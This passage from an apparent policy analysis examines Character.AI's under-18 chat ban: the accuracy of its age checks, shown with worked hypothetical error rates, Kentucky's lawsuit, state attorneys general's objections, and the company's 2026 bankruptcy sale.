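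Character.AI introduced the age checks unevenly. In mid-November 2025, PiunikaWeb found adults who had been warned they would lose chat but had no option to verify their age. A moderator referred them to a help page, which said that the feature was arriving gradually and that users who couldn't see it didn't need to act yet. On the day of the deadline, the checks were still limited to the United States, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no interruptions. These forum posts don't show how many people had trouble, but they suggest that outside the United States the ban at first still depended largely on the birth date users had given.

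### What the error rates would mean

Suppose a service has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors, and its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 200,000 minors, who continue chatting as adults, and flags 900,000 of the 18 million adults. A third of the people it flags are adults, even though it is right about 95% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

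The service could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also ask more adults to prove their age. The right-hand column shows a stricter setting, which is also hypothetical.

| | Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | Catches 95% of minors, flags 10% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 1,800,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Minors missed | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 900,000 | 1,800,000 |
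| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 49% |

The stricter setting challenges nine more adults for each extra minor it catches. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm each mistake does. A missed minor gets the adult service without any of the protections for teenagers. A challenged adult may only have to take a selfie, which is usually a much smaller harm and favors the stricter setting. But many people tell characters about their sex lives or their mental health, and some won't want to show their face or passport to a company connected with those conversations, even though refusing means losing the feature they came for.

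The appeal also produces errors. If all 1.8 million flagged minors in the left-hand column took the selfie check and one in 20 passed as an adult, another 90,000 would get back into chat.

A high catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose 1.5 million of the 2 million minors had given their real birth dates, so the service could identify them without a model. To reach 90% overall, the model would have to find only 300,000 of the other 500,000, or 60% of the minors who had lied about their age. The 60% rate is the better measure of the new system, because the old one already caught the minors who told the truth.

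Character.AI does not appear to have published error rates for its age model or its selfie check. No independent test of the system since November 2025 appears to be public, although one may exist. Nobody outside the company can therefore say whether the real checks perform better or worse than the hypothetical ones.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect. It was the first lawsuit by a US state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

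Kentucky alleges that the service lacks parental controls, adequate filters and an effective way to keep out users below a certain age. It also alleges that the company collected personal details from young children without their parents' consent and concealed that it used those details to improve its language model. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reported that the state wants civil penalties and a court order against further use of what it calls "dangerous technology".

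Kentucky's data protection law requires parental consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13. Character.AI's minimum age was 13, so it officially had no such users, but an 11-year-old could get an account by claiming to be older. The age model doesn't necessarily solve this, because a system designed to separate minors from adults may not distinguish a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. The law had come into force only a week before the suit, so it may not apply to the company's earlier conduct. But the state also sued under its consumer protection act. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the state claims under that act that the company later reused people's data for training and hid what it did with children's data.

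Coleman's office said children could easily get around the ban with a false birthday, and that Stories still let minors set up explicit, romantic and violent scenes. The birthday objection applies more to the old system than to the new one, which uses an age model to catch accounts with false adult birth dates. Kentucky's objection would still hold in practice if the model missed many of those accounts.

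A spokesperson for Character.AI said the company was reviewing the allegations and had invested significantly in safety for under-18s. The spokesperson said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat. The company had been talking to Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that Kentucky had chosen to sue.

### The states' notice and its four objections

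Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. They wanted the court and any buyer to know which problems a new owner would have to deal with, but they were not suing or formally opposing a sale at that point. Several of the states had been investigating the company since the Garcia lawsuit and had tried to agree terms with it, but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

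Citing Kentucky's complaint, the states said the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That is just under 10%, which fits the share Anand gave in October 2025. But both figures rely on the ages users declared, and one person can open several accounts. The states thought the company had probably recorded a significant amount of minors' data as adults' data, because it had no adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025.

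The states listed nine conditions for a buyer (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Several concern safeguards that Character.AI already had in some form, including effective age checks, restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and protections for users in crisis. The states also wanted the buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. They made four objections to the existing ban.

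One objection to the ban is that it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors. This is true of every age limit, including those for alcohol and cinema tickets, so it isn't a reason to reject the ban. How serious the problem is depends on how many minors Character.AI misses. The company hasn't published its error rates, which counts against it because no one else could show that the number is small.

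The objection that minors can circumvent the ban applies to every online age check, but there is reason to expect more attempts on Character.AI. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, notes that minors may have less incentive to get around age checks when the restrictions don't spoil the service for them. Character.AI gave them a strong incentive by removing the feature teenagers used most. The company had already made a false birth date less useful by adding the age model. On paper, this met the states' demand for checks that don't rely only on declared ages, so the remaining question is whether those checks work.

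The states were also right that the ban does not cover Stories. The set choices in Stories largely remove the risk of dependence but do much less to prevent explicit or violent scenes. Kentucky's examples are allegations, and neither the state nor the company appears to have published figures on how often such scenes occur.

The states' last objection was that the ban is voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer. Character.AI had effectively conceded that the ban was voluntary when it told Kentucky that it was doing more than the law required. Anand had also said that he expected typed chat to return for teenagers eventually, so the existing management did not see the ban as permanent either. The company was up for sale, and a new owner would soon decide whether to keep the ban.

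### The bankruptcy sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and in its filing it also cited high costs and potential liabilities from litigation.

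The company did not mention the under-18 ban in its announcement, and press accounts of its filings don't link the losses to the ban, though it could still have contributed. The service had about 20 million monthly users when the company announced the ban and 12 million a year later, according to a Justice Department filing described in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Declared minors made up less than a tenth of the earlier total, so their departure alone can't explain a fall of about 40%. Undeclared minors and adults who disliked the age checks may also have left, but competition or bad publicity could equally account for much of the drop.

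The company said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. In November it chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's standard contract for buyers contained none of the states' nine conditions.

The version of the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November mentioned age assurance and minors, but it gave teenagers no lasting protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character.AI made statements to the buyer about its age checks and its dealings with regulators, and that these expire when the sale closes. The buyer did not commit to any safety rules after the sale. The contract also required a court order that imposes no obligations on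 the buyer beyond those it has accepted. If the final deal kept this term, a judge who required the buyer to keep the under-18 chat ban might give it a reason to withdraw.

A slightly larger coalition, of 41 states and the District of Columbia, formally objected on 20 November. It argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The states also opposed the sale of users' conversations and asked the court to at least exclude those of children. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reported that the judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder after the company identified its financial backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.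 The ruling did not decide whether the sale could go through.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that the buyer would keep the platform running and was "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. The announcement did not mention any binding duty to keep the under-18 restrictions or the age checks. The final terms may differ from the November contract, since the bid more than tripled. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

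The company also said it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer. This appears to answer one of the states' main complaints, but it again depends on age assurance, because the company can hold back only the accounts it has identified as minors'. In the hypothetical example, the 200,000 missed minors would move to the new owner as adults, along with their chats. The company did not say whether teenagers could open new accounts under the new owner, or what they could do with those accounts.

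Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale doesn't remove what the language model has already learned from their chats. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. One precedent for a strict remedy is from 2022, when WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built on data from children under 13. A similar order against Character.AI could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, and the company would first have to establish which conversations came from children.

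### Legal duties and voluntary limits

The sale strengthens the case for putting protections into law. A buyer can drop the previous owner's policies, but it has to obey the laws of the states where it operates, even if its contract doesn't require the same protections. A law can also cover competing apps, which would reduce the risk that teenagers move to a service with fewer protections. And it can require companies to disclose how well their age checks work, which Character.AI has not done voluntarily.

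Farley of Chamber of Progress, who welcomed the ban as self-regulation, told Bloomberg Government that the First Amendment is about private actors choosing what they say and to whom, and that it encourages decisions like Character.AI's. A law that forced every company to make the same choice could face a First Amendment challenge, and the court in Garcia's case left open whether a character's replies count as speech. Voluntary limits are also easier to adjust as evidence comes in, which has some value while the effects of long chats remain uncertain. But a company that is losing money and users can also adjust them for commercial reasons.

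A law that protects only users whom a company knows to be minors gives the company a reason not to find out users' ages. Colorado tried to close this gap with a 2024 amendment to its privacy act, which imposes heightened duties on platforms that know a user is under 18 or "willfully disregard" that fact. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examined Character.AI, TikTok and Roblox under that standard and identified five practices that bear on users' ages, including declared ages and age-related data in network traffic. An age model adds to what a company knows, so a rule like Colorado's makes it harder for the company to ignore an account that the model has flagged.

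A stricter legal duty to find minors means more adults have to provide selfies and identity documents. Legal duties also protect teenagers only in the ways the law specifies. Several states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), a news summary. The sale is due to close the day before. The new owner would have to follow those laws, but it could still reopen teenage chat in any state that requires safeguards but not a ban.
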